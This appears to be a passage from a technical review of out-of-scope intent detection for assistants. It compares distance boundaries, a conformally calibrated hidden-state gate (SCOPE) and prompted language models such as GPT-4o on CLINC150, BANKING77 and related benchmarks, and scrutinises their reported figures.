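| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

The gap seems to have almost closed, but much of the change comes from the tests.

Some of the early gap came from the share of unknown requests in each test rather than their closeness to the supported intents. With 75% of the intents known, unknown requests make up 41% of the CLINC150 test and 25% of the BANKING77 test. A detector that catches 70% of unknown requests and wrongly rejects 12% of known ones on both tests would get an unknown F1 of 75% on CLINC150 and 68% on BANKING77. That difference accounts for about 7 points of the adaptive boundary's 17-point gap.

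DROID's small gap is even harder to interpret because Rashwan and colleagues also added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to the BANKING77 and StackOverflow tests. Their figures for the older methods match those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, whose BANKING77 test had no such additions. At the 75% share, the BANKING77 test therefore contains 760 held-out banking requests and 1,200 added requests, mostly about other subjects. If the detector in the previous paragraph caught 97% of the added requests, its unknown F1 would rise from 68% to 86% even if it handled banking questions exactly as before. DROID could have scored its 91.2% while missing as many as about 42% of the held-out banking requests, though only if it caught every added request and rejected no supported one.

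A more serious doubt is whether the classifier was trained on requests from the intents that were supposed to be unknown to it. Zawbaa and colleagues write that the unselected intents served as out-of-scope examples, and both papers count those intents' requests in the training column of their data tables. But Rashwan and colleagues describe the same intents as unknown at test time and name only mixtures and unrelated questions as training outliers, so the question remains open.

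Xu and colleagues get a small gap without adding far requests to BANKING77. They also exclude CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests from the test, so unknown requests are equally common in both test sets. But they used some out-of-scope examples to set the width of the boundaries, which breaks the usual rules, and they compare results on their own split of the data with older results on a different split.

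Their known F1 is also very low, at 66.3% on CLINC150. Needless rejections can explain only a small part of this, because an unknown F1 of 87.1% means the system wrongly rejected at most about 10% of known requests. Most of the errors must come from the separate models that choose an intent after a request has passed the boundary, as Xu and colleagues suggest. The boundary uses a small sentence encoder that they didn't fine-tune on the known intents. Fine-tuning would pull sibling intents into the known clusters, so skipping it may be why the encoder does comparatively well on banking requests.

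The rerun by Zou and colleagues is the fairest comparison over time because they used BERT, the same draws and the same test sets for every method. With 25% of the intents known, overall accuracy was 7.5 points higher on CLINC150 than on BANKING77 for the adaptive boundary and 6.8 points higher for their ellipsoids. With 75% known, the gaps were 6.1 and 7.0 points, respectively. The ellipsoids improved accuracy on both datasets by similar amounts, so the gap between the datasets stayed about as wide.

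### A sibling inside the sphere

Softmax can give a high probability to a request far from every training example. A spherical boundary around each intent fixes this because the system rejects any request that is far enough away in any direction. Giving each intent its own radius also helps when some intents are more varied than others. If transfer requests lie up to 5 units from their centre and balance requests only up to 2, a shared radius of 5 accepts an out-of-scope request 3 units from the balance centre, while a radius of 2 for the balance intent rejects it.

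In the two-dimensional example used for Mahalanobis distance, the freeze request lay 1.4 units from the lost-card centre, while an unusually worded lost-card report and the weather question both lay at 4.0. A boundary of radius 3 accepts the freeze request and rejects the other two. An ellipsoid of the right shape would accept the unusual report and still reject the weather question, but neither shape can exclude the freeze request without also excluding supported requests that lie further out. Using two clusters per intent would help only if the freeze request happened to fall in a gap between them.

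Negative examples also fail to cover requests this close to a supported intent. Liu, Li and colleagues shrink a sphere using examples from other known intents, such as balances and transfers, which are far from the freeze request in the example. Mixtures of lost-card and balance requests mostly lie between those two clusters, whereas the freeze request lies on the far side of the lost-card centre. A mixture that is nine-tenths lost-card does fall inside the lost-card cluster, but so do genuine lost-card reports, so the classifier gets contradictory labels for the same region.

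DA-ADB and contrastive training reshape the embeddings so that each known intent forms a tighter cluster, but a tighter lost-card cluster may still include the freeze request. The deliberately confusing banking split described earlier would test these boundaries better than another random split, particularly if researchers reported how many requests from each held-out intent fell inside the sphere of the most similar supported intent.

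## A rejection gate inside a frozen language model

A company can run an assistant on a large language model without fine-tuning it on the supported intents. The assistant then has no intent classifier to supply a confidence score, but the model still computes an embedding of the request at each of its layers, called a hidden state. A small detector can read a hidden state before the model writes any answer. *SCOPE*, which Li, Wang and colleagues at the University of Liverpool published in June 2026, presents such a detector, which acts as a gate that lets a request through or rejects it. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change. The gate added only 0.2 milliseconds to a 9.6-millisecond pass through the model.

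### Choosing a layer

Li and colleagues represent a request by the hidden state of its last token, since a model that reads from left to right has processed the whole request only at that point. At each layer ℓ, they fit a logistic regression, which they call a linear readout:

S_ℓ(x) = σ(w_ℓᵀ z_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ).

Here z_ℓ(x) is the hidden state, w_ℓ and b_ℓ are the readout's learned weights, and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The readout is trained to score supported requests low and out-of-scope text high, so it needs examples of out-of-scope text, unlike Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence.

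They fit the readout on 70% of the out-of-scope examples and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on the other 30%, but they use the same in-scope requests for both steps. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the readout has 4,096 weights, enough to fit many peculiarities of those requests, so the chosen layer may do less well on new requests than another layer would. The final test avoids this problem by using fresh requests.

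### A threshold from supported requests alone

The next step, conformal calibration, uses supported requests that played no part in the fitting. The developer chooses a budget ε for false rejections, scores M of these requests, and sets the threshold τ so that a share 1 − ε of the scores lies at or below it. The gate rejects any request that scores above τ. For a new supported request x,

P(S(x) > τ) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1).

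Suppose a bank calibrates with 20 supported requests and a false-rejection budget of 10%, and the four highest scores are 0.31, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.90. The threshold is the 18th-lowest score, 0.38. A new supported request's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 positions below, between and above the 20 scores. Three of those positions are above 0.38, so the chance of a false rejection is 3/21, or 14.3%, just under the bound of 14.8%.

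*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial, gives a rule that keeps the chance of a false rejection within the budget. The rule takes the score with rank (M + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In the example, this is the 19th-lowest score, 0.52, and the chance of a false rejection falls to 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 calibration requests, that chance differs between the two rules by about 0.1 percentage points.

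The argument depends only on ranks, so it holds for any score, even a useless one. A gate that scored requests at random would meet a 10% budget for false rejections but catch only about 10% of out-of-scope requests. If "Freeze my card until Monday" scores 0.20 in the example, the gate accepts it. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers false rejections, not missed out-of-scope requests.

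The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a 5% budget and 100 calibration requests, a particular gate's false rejection rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 1,000 requests, roughly the number the tutorial recommends, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. Li and colleagues used a 5% budget and measured rates between 1.1% and 4.5% on four datasets and 8.6% on CLINC150's banking requests. The 8.6% could be due to chance if the calibration set was small.

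Conformal thresholds can still be more dependable than the usual alternatives. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested language models as classifiers with a target of 1% false positives. Conformal calibration stayed within the target on data like the calibration set, while other calibration methods missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average. But each threshold is calibrated for one exact set-up. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that the guarantee can fail if a developer changes the numerical precision of the model's weights or the randomness of its output after calibration. Lower precision changes the hidden states, so a bank that compresses its model this way to save memory should recalibrate the gate.

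*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a different score from the inner layers. The method switches off more and more of a layer's most active neurons until the model changes its answer, and treats a question as suspicious if the answer changes early. False alarms stayed within the bound at every threshold for a model specialised in eye care, and at most thresholds for one specialised in mental health. But the method takes much more computation than a readout of one hidden state, because it has to generate an answer after each round and have GPT-4o compare it with the original.

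### Evidence from a stream of requests

One rejection could easily be a false one. Li and colleagues therefore add a test of whether the gate rejects a whole stream of requests more often than calibration allows. The evidence starts at 1, and each request multiplies it by

- p₁/ε̄ if the gate rejects the request, or
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε̄) if the gate accepts it,

where ε̄ is the calibration bound, ε + 1/(M + 1), and p₁ is a higher rejection rate that the developer chooses in advance. With p₁ at 0.30 and ε̄ close to 0.05, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 6 and an acceptance by about 0.74. The system issues a certificate, a formal finding that the stream differs from the supported requests, once the evidence reaches 100. Three rejections in a row are enough, since 6 × 6 × 6 is 216.

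If the gate rejects no more than 5% of the stream, the average factor is at most 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74, which rounds to 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the developer checks it.

A certificate describes the stream and gives little information about single requests. With these settings, the evidence tends to grow once the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests. A stream of only unsupported requests can therefore receive a certificate even if the gate rejects just one in five of them. But if 10% of a bank's traffic is unsupported, and the gate rejects all of it along with 5% of the supported requests, the rejection rate is 14.5% and the evidence hardly grows. A lower p₁ would make the test more sensitive to such mixed traffic, but the out-of-scope streams in the experiments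 contained no supported requests.

### Six tests, from film reviews to paraphrases

Li and colleagues test the gate under six conditions. They use the example texts to fit the readout and choose the layer, and the test texts make up the stream.

| Test | Supported texts | Out-of-scope examples | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Text from a German–English translation dataset |
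| Another task | Forum posts (20 Newsgroups) | Questions (TREC) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
| Another domain | CLINC150 travel | A "near split" of CLINC150 | CLINC150 banking |
| New intents | 38 intents of BANKING77 | BANKING77's out-of-scope side | The other 39 intents |
| Paraphrases | The same 38 intents | Forum posts (20 Newsgroups) | 500 paraphrases of supported requests |
| No shift | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Other film reviews from SST-2 |

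Only the test of new intents uses near out-of-scope requests. For a travel assistant, banking questions are far out-of-scope requests, although they resemble the supported requests in style and length. The paraphrases are in scope, so the gate should accept them.

The linear gate was also tested on six models besides Llama 2, including three sizes of Qwen2.5, with five random splits of the data for each. All seven models separated the far texts almost perfectly, and most did well on the change from travel to banking. On the new banking intents, both AUROC and the share of streams that received a certificate were much lower across the models. With no shift, AUROC stayed near 0.5 and few streams received a certificate, as they should.

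### The comparison on Llama 2

A separate test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 compares the linear gate with standard scores. The table gives AUROC for five sets of supported texts. The directional gate is a simpler readout that learns from the same examples as the linear gate but uses only the direction from the average in-scope hidden state to the average out-of-scope one.

| Score | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | BANKING77 |
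|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.671 |
| Softmax | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.912 | 0.468 |
| Directional gate | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.700 |
| Linear gate | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance falls from 0.999 with film reviews to 0.671 on the BANKING77 split. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, on new categories of news. Softmax confidence does slightly worse than chance on BANKING77. The published BANKING77 figures for energy and cosine distance are identical to four decimal places in both AUROC and error rate. This suggests a copying mistake, so the table omits them.

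The linear gate scores higher, but it was trained on labelled out-of-scope examples, while Mahalanobis distance uses none. It also uses the best layer, whereas the standard distance scores use the last one. The choice of layer seems to matter less than the labelled examples, because Mahalanobis distance at a selected layer still reaches only 0.70 on the BANKING77 split in a later analysis in the same paper.

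The baselines may also be weaker than necessary. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the original LLaMA models without fine-tuning and held out half of CLINC150's banking intents. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.896 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.891 with cosine distance. Li and colleagues report 0.799 and 0.534 with the same two distances for Llama 2 on CLINC150 banking. They don't say which requests they held out, so the tests may differ in difficulty, but the low cosine figure also suggests that the details of how a score is computed strongly affect the result.

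Larger models did better in the 2023 experiments. With a 65-billion-parameter model, the two distances reached 0.951 and 0.956 on the banking intents, but thresholds that accepted 95% of supported requests also accepted 26% and 20% of the unsupported ones. Liu, Zhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning considerably improved detection of near requests.

If the linear gate's result is sound, the hidden states contain information about the BANKING77 split that distance does not capture. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found a similar gap on a set of tweets. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated hate speech from ordinary posts with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from the ordinary posts, computed from the same nine features, reached only 0.444, so it tended to rank hate speech as more normal than the ordinary posts.

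This happens because a group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of the group's centre plus the group's variance. Suppose that, along one direction, supported requests have their centre at the reference point and a variance of 4, while unsupported requests have a centre 1 unit away and a variance of 1. The averages are 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the unsupported requests are closer to the reference point on average, even though their centre is further away. A bank's classifier could produce this result if the supported requests were varied and the unsupported ones formed a few tight groups among them.

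### An AUROC of 0.958 and one of 0.45

Li and colleagues then compare readouts of the same selected layer on all six tests. In the table, "rejected" is the share of test texts that score above the conformal threshold with a 5% budget.

| Test | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Another task | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
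| Another domain | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| New intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| No shift | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

In the test on another task, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.84 but rejects none of the unfamiliar texts. This can happen when those texts all get similar scores. If they all scored higher than 84% of supported texts, AUROC would be 0.84, but none would exceed a threshold set above 95% of supported texts.

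The linear readout's result on the new banking intents is harder to understand. Its AUROC of 0.45 is worse than chance, and its 4% recall is no better than a random score's. In the comparison on Llama 2, the same type of readout reached 0.958 on what looks like the same split. In a further threshold check, the gate rejected 94.5% of the unsupported BANKING77 requests and only 1.4% of the supported ones.

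The readouts probably scored so differently because they learned from different out-of-scope examples. One trained to separate banking requests from forum posts wouldn't necessarily learn to separate one set of banking requests from another, so 0.45 would be unsurprising. One trained on requests from the unsupported banking intents could well reach 0.958. Mahalanobis distance doesn't use those examples, and its score barely changes between the two analyses (0.671 and 0.70), which fits this explanation. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such an effect can be. Its linear classifiers on hidden states were at least 98.8% accurate on harmful and harmless requests from the sources they were trained on, but recognised at most 43% of harmful requests from two other sources.

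The appendix of *SCOPE* doesn't support this explanation. It lists the "Banking77 OOD-side training split" as the source for the test of new intents, and forum posts only for the paraphrase test. The two groups of 38 and 39 intents make up all 77 in the dataset, so the training examples must come from the same 39 intents as the test requests. A readout trained on them should do far better than 0.45. The comparison on Llama 2 doesn't name its out-of-scope examples.

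A difference between models is also an unlikely cause, because results on this split were poor across the seven models, including Llama 2. An error in the appendix or the experiment could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

If the 0.958 is right, it probably measures how well the gate recognises unsupported intents it has learned from examples, like the good results on near requests in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*. It is not evidence that the gate would catch a request to set a spending limit if the training examples included no such request.

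### Harmless paraphrases and new intents

Mahalanobis distance separates the paraphrases from ordinary supported requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC is only 0.70 for requests the assistant doesn't support. At the calibrated threshold, the gate would reject every supported request written in the paraphrased style and accept 82% of unsupported requests written in the usual style.

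The developer had set this threshold to reject about 5% of supported requests. The paraphrases don't contradict the theorem behind it, which applies only when new requests come from the same source as the calibration requests. But a customer can't know that a polite rewording falls outside the guarantee. The test on streams doesn't help either, because with Mahalanobis distance every stream of paraphrases received a certificate, compared with 76% of the streams of new intents.

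Other scores fitted to supported requests also rejected paraphrases far more often than new intents. Nearest-neighbour distance rejected 73% of the paraphrases and 9% of the new intents. A score that measures how far a request departs from the main directions of variation in the supported ones rejected 89% and 12%. A quirk in the covariance matrix therefore doesn't explain why Mahalanobis distance fails.

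These scores measure how unusual a hidden state is in any respect, and a hidden state represents more than the intent. In Arora, Huang and He's terms, the paraphrases are a background shift and the new intents are a semantic shift, and here the background shift is much larger in hidden space. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that changes that don't alter the class also disturb out-of-distribution detectors for images.

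A likely reason is that hidden states can reflect a sentence's words more than its meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared most of its words but had a different meaning. In the hidden states of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was often closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. For a bank that supports cancelling cards, "freeze my card" would be such a distractor for "cancel my card". Representing a sentence by its last token, as SCOPE does, tended to give worse results than averaging over all its tokens.

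The linear readout rejected only 13% of the paraphrases. It had learned to separate banking requests from forum posts, and a paraphrased banking request is still very different from a forum post, so the low rate doesn't show that the readout responds to intent and ignores wording. With a recall of only 4% on the new intents, there is no evidence that the linear readouts in this analysis are sensitive to intent.

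The paraphrase result has its own weakness, because Qwen2.5-14B wrote all 500 paraphrases. Mahalanobis distance may have detected that model's habits of phrasing and punctuation rather than the rewording itself. BANKING77 already contains many people's wordings of each intent, and the calibrated gate accepts most of them. The last token, perhaps a full stop that customers leave out, can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the hidden states over all tokens also revealed the paraphrases. Text length might also contribute. In Saghir's tests, one score's AUROC for spam messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after he compared only texts of similar length.

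Paraphrases written by people would show how much of the effect comes from machine style, and having Qwen rewrite the unsupported requests would also help. Ordinary customers may well trigger fewer false rejections than these results suggest. The problem would remain for customers who have a language model write or translate their messages, since those messages would be similar to the text that the gate rejected.

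The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of the seven has more than 14 billion parameters. Larger Qwen2.5 models generally separated out-of-scope text better than smaller ones, so a current model might do better on the banking intents, but it might still be sensitive to wording. Rizwan and colleagues also tested newer models trained to produce embeddings. These recognised paraphrases almost perfectly when the distractors named a different person or thing, but did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

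A developer could restore the guarantee by adding machine-written paraphrases to the calibration set. But with Mahalanobis distance, nearly all the paraphrases score higher than ordinary supported requests, so the threshold would have to rise far to accept them. Only 18% of the new intents exceeded the old threshold, and even fewer would exceed the new one.

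## Language models asked to choose an intent or none

A developer can also prompt a language model with a list of the supported intents and a fallback option for everything else, and ask it to pick one for the customer's request. The model's choice is the decision, so the developer doesn't have to fit a readout or set a threshold.

The intent names give a language model information that a fine-tuned classifier lacks. The classifier represents "report lost card" only as an output number and has to learn from examples what that number stands for. A language model learned the difference between cancelling and freezing in pre-training, so it can compare "Freeze my card until Monday" with the intent's name and detect the mismatch.

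Listing the intents by name in the prompt also makes them easy to change. Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's 150 intents between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa fine-tuned on the first app's intents classified 96.8% of that app's requests correctly and 0% of the second app's, because it had no outputs for the second app's intents. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only the names of the relevant app's intents, classified 94.3% of the first app's requests correctly and 93.9% of the second's. A bank that starts to support freezes would only have to add a line to the prompt.

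Haiku detected 85.6% of CLINC150's original out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa 58.1%, but RoBERTa was more accurate on supported requests, classifying 96.0% correctly against Haiku's 89.2%. The published recall and F1 imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests and RoBERTa about 10, so most of Haiku's errors on supported requests came from choosing the wrong intent. Haiku took about a second per request, and RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds.

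### GPT-4o with half of the intents held out

Sali and Toraman tested prompted models on requests close to the supported ones. Besides BANKING77 and CLINC150, they used DSTC Finance and BIT3. DSTC Finance is a public dataset with 38 intents. BIT3 consists of three sets of requests from real banking, insurance and telecommunications assistants, with 58 to 88 intents in each set. They held out half of the intents in every dataset.

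Their prompts rely on tool calling, a feature that lets a language model output a call to a named function instead of free text. GPT-4o had to call one tool from a set containing one for each supported intent and one named "fallback". Some versions of the prompt gave only the tool names, and others included 10 or 45 example requests with each name.

The table compares these prompts with the thresholded classifier from the section on softmax confidence. In the last three rows, the classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it. The column of rejected supported requests is an estimate from the published recall and F1.

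| Method | BANKING77: recall | BANKING77: supported requests rejected | BANKING77: in-scope F1 | CLINC150: recall | CLINC150: in-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 42.5% | – | 92.7% | 56.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o, names only | 66.0% | 18% | 77.2% | 82.9% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent | 54.9% | 4% | 90.6% | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o, 45 examples per intent | 53.9% | 3% | 90.7% | 85.6% | 95.7% |
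| Classifier, then balanced check | 62.7% | 5% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| Classifier, then contrastive check | 70.7% | 6% | 93.3% | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Classifier, then sceptical check | 84.0% | 12% | 89.7% | 99.4% | 90.5% |

The classifier's row has no estimate for BANKING77 because its published out-of-scope F1 and recall are inconsistent. An F1 of 61.1% requires a recall of at least 44.0%, but the published recall is lower, so one of the two figures must be slightly wrong.

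Given only the intent names, GPT-4o caught far more unsupported banking requests than the classifier did, but it also rejected almost a fifth of the supported ones. Its in-scope F1 was 15 points lower than the classifier's.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores shouldn't be taken as what current models can do. Sali and Toraman also note how quickly models are changing. On BANKING77 with names only, GPT-4o's out-of-scope F1 was 71.6%. An earlier study reported 33.8% for GPT-3.5, but the prompts and splits differed.

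### Why examples lowered recall

Giving GPT-4o 45 examples per intent on BANKING77 made it more likely to accept both supported and unsupported requests. It wrongly rejected 3% of supported requests, down from about 18%, but its recall on unsupported requests fell from 66.0% to 53.9%.

A likely reason is that an intent is usually broader than its name. A declined payment may belong under an intent whose name mentions only a card that doesn't work, and a model given only the name will often choose the fallback. Examples show the model how broadly the developers apply that name, and it then interprets the other names broadly too. As a result, it recognizes more of the supported requests but misses more of the similar requests that aren't supported.

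Long prompts are a less convincing explanation. Language models can overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, and 45 examples for each of 38 or 39 intents add up to about 1,700 requests, but most of the fall in recall came with the first 10 examples. Recall also rose only to 56.4% when Sali and Toraman showed GPT-4o just the five intents most similar to the request by embedding, with 45 examples each.

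The effect of examples on recall varies. They raised it on CLINC150. On BIT3's banking requests, they left recall almost unchanged (84.9% and 84.5%) but raised in-scope F1 from 72.9% to 90.2%. On the insurance requests, recall fell from 80.7% to 72.2%. As Sali and Toraman suggest, the intent names in BIT3 are probably noisier than those in the public datasets, so there is more for examples to correct.

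CLINC150's intents are also easier to tell apart. Every GPT-4o method in the table has recall 15 to 34 points higher on CLINC150 than on BANKING77, although both tests used held-out intents. Sali and Toraman attribute the low scores on BANKING77 to misleading names, noisy examples and requests that fit more than one intent.

Some of the misses on BANKING77 may therefore be defensible. If the assistant supports the intent for a card that doesn't work but not the one for a virtual card that doesn't work, accepting a complaint about a virtual card still fits the supported intent's name, because a virtual card is a card. The scoring counts this as a missed out-of-scope request. The miss matters to the customer only if the two problems need different answers, and the name doesn't show whether they do.

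### A classifier proposes and a language model checks

In Sali and Toraman's hybrid method, the small classifier picks the most likely supported intent. GPT-4o then receives the request and up to 45 examples of that intent, and decides only whether the request belongs to it, rather than choosing among 38 intents and a fallback.

The question to GPT-4o had three versions. The balanced prompt favours neither answer. The sceptical prompt, called OOD-focused, instructs GPT-4o to lean towards rejection. The contrastive prompt adds examples of the classifier's second and third choices to show where the proposed intent borders on similar ones.

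On BANKING77, changing the balanced prompt to the sceptical one raised recall by 21 points and lowered in-scope F1 by about three points. This is a good trade-off if unsupported requests are as common as supported ones, as they were in the test. But if 100 near out-of-scope requests arrived with every 1,000 supported ones, the sceptical prompt would catch 84 of them and wrongly reject about 116 supported requests. The balanced prompt would catch 63 and wrongly reject about 45. The wording of the prompt acts as a threshold, but a developer can't adjust it as finely as a numerical threshold or predict the effect of a change without testing it.

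The narrower question helped weaker models most. On CLINC150 with names only, recall was 81.3% for GPT-4o in a second run of the experiment, 54.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 55.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With the balanced check, all three reached 95% to 97%. On BIT3's insurance requests, Llama's recall rose from 45.6% to 72.5%.

If the classifier proposes the wrong intent for a supported request, the check can't correct it, because GPT-4o can only accept that intent or reject the request. Sending every request to GPT-4o also adds cost and delay, even when the right intent is obvious.

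### Seven models on requests from real customers

Arora, Jain and Merugu found much lower recall a year earlier, in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*. They tested four Claude and three Mistral models from 2023 and 2024 on HINT3, which contains messages to three live chatbots, and on AID3, which contains three sets of shopping questions from Amazon. The datasets have between 8 and 59 intents, and a request in AID3 can have several.

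Arora, Jain and Merugu, unlike Sali and Toraman, replaced the intents' names with codes so that the models couldn't use accidental clues in the names. They supplied descriptions of the intents that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the training data. For each request, they also included the most similar training examples from each intent and asked the model to reason before answering.

Mistral Large did best, with an average out-of-scope recall of 64% over the six datasets, and Claude 3 Haiku followed with 60%. These averages conceal large differences:

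| Dataset | Mistral Large | Claude 3 Haiku | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT3, mattress shop | 64.6% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| HINT3, fitness supplements | 77.1% | 71.6% | 59.2% |
| HINT3, online gaming | 60.2% | 56.1% | 66.5% |
| AID3, ALC | 94.5% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| AID3, ADP | 61.5% | 59.3% | 15.4% |
| AID3, OADP | 26.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

ALC contains questions from the early stages of shopping for one type of product, and ADP contains questions from later stages for six types. OADP has late-stage questions similar to ADP's, but they come from a public question-and-answer forum and cover more than ten types of product. Its examples and intents came from ADP. Each of the seven models caught less than 30% of OADP's out-of-scope requests, and Haiku caught two of 56.

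The forum questions differed in source as well as in intent, which may explain part of the drop. But a change of style alone usually makes a detector reject too many requests, whereas these models accepted almost everything. Perhaps the unsupported forum questions were similar enough to late-stage shopping questions to fit the descriptions. With only 56 requests, the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between OADP and ALC is too large to be chance.

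Arora, Jain and Merugu also trained the small classifier, a sentence encoder called SetFit, on artificial out-of-scope examples. They made these by deleting keywords from supported requests or replacing them with random letters, so "looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a RTYUH". The extra training raised SetFit's average recall from 38% to 49%. On the gaming company's messages, it beat all seven language models.

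### Broader intents and longer lists

To find out why the language models accepted so many out-of-scope requests, Arora, Jain and Merugu ran a controlled experiment with 20 narrow intents about buying laptops. Ten cover requests for a recommendation, such as "show laptops under 50k", and the other ten cover questions about a particular product, such as "are these laptops under 50k". They made broader intents by merging up to five narrow ones from the same group, and varied the number of intents in the list from one to five. They averaged the results for each combination over ten random versions of the task.

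The language models became clearly worse at detecting out-of-scope requests as intents grew broader and as the list grew longer. The classifier's detection declined less. Merging intents hardly affected how accurately the language models classified supported requests, so a developer who measures only that accuracy wouldn't notice that detection had become worse.

The measure was AUROC, but a model that only chooses an intent or none gives every request one of two scores. AUROC then equals the average of out-of-scope recall and the share of supported requests accepted. An AUROC of 0.75 could mean that the model detects 60% of out-of-scope requests and accepts 90% of supported ones.

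The result for broad intents makes sense for a model that works from descriptions. If one intent covers recommendations by price, special offer and delivery date, its description will be close to "recommend a laptop". A question about laptops with a good warranty fits that description, even if the assistant has no warranty data. Similarly, a request to freeze a card fits an intent described as "manage a card", even if the bank's assistant can't freeze cards. It would fit less well if the description were "report a card lost or stolen and order a replacement".

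Sali and Toraman tested much longer lists of intents. They held out a quarter of CLINC150's intents and supported a third, two thirds or all of the rest. The out-of-scope requests stayed the same, and each longer list included all the intents in the shorter ones. The table shows GPT-4o's out-of-scope recall.

| Method | 37 intents | 74 intents | 112 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 87.4% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
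| 10 examples per intent | 91.0% | 86.8% | 78.1% |
| Classifier, then balanced check | 97.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| Classifier, then contrastive check | 96.8% | 95.7% | 94.0% |

A longer list gives the model more text to process and makes it more likely that some supported intent resembles the request. This crowding also shortens distances between embeddings. The hybrid method partly separates the effects of length and crowding, because its prompt stays about the same length however many intents there are. Its recall fell by about three points, compared with nine and thirteen for the other prompts. This suggests that much of the loss comes from the difficulty of choosing from a long list, and the rest comes from crowding.

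The pattern was less regular on BIT3's insurance requests. With examples, recall fell from 87.9% to 63.7% as the list grew from 17 intents to 51. With the contrastive check, recall rose slightly, from 90.2% to 93.4%, but the F1 for telling in-scope from out-of-scope requests fell by ten points, partly because the number of supported requests in the test also grew.

Arora, Jain and Merugu proposed a remedy that also takes the fallback out of the list:

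1. Ask the model to choose one of the supported intents, with no fallback.
2. Take the model's hidden state for the request and compute its average cosine similarity to the training examples of the chosen intent.
3. Reject the request if the similarity is too low.

They tried this with Mistral-7B on HINT3. The second step needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

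| Chatbot | Recall before | Recall after | In-scope accuracy before | In-scope accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 46.5% | 71.5% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Fitness supplements | 37.6% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 73.6% |
| Online gaming | 20.5% | 95.0% | 68.9% | 41.1% |

Overall accuracy rose for all three chatbots. The gaming company's rose the most, from 36% to 78%, but most of its messages are out of scope. If only 100 out-of-scope messages arrived with every 1,000 supported ones, the same changes would lower overall accuracy from about 64% to 46%. A developer could choose a milder threshold, but this would reduce recall somewhat. The remedy also reintroduces a distance score and its weakness, which is that a request to freeze a card may lie close to the lost-card examples.

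### Passing on only the uncertain requests

Sending every request to a large model is expensive, so several systems use routing, in which a small classifier handles the requests it can classify with high confidence and passes on the rest. Arora, Jain and Merugu ran their classifier up to 20 times on each request, randomly switching off a tenth of the network each time, and generally passed the request on when the runs produced different intents. With Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, routing gave an average F1 of 0.697, compared with 0.736 when Haiku handled every request, and cut the average delay from 2.3 seconds to 1.3.

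Zaera and colleagues' 2025 system measures uncertainty by trying to rebuild a request's embedding from a small set of typical embeddings. If the error is large, the system passes the request to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model is given descriptions of the classifier's three best guesses and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

They fine-tuned Llama for this choice without any real out-of-scope requests. For each training request, they made one example with the classifier's three guesses and the right answer, and another with three randomly chosen wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". On their own users' requests, with Llama deciding every case, fine-tuning raised recall from 40% to 70% and in-scope accuracy from 77% to 86%, with almost no change in precision.

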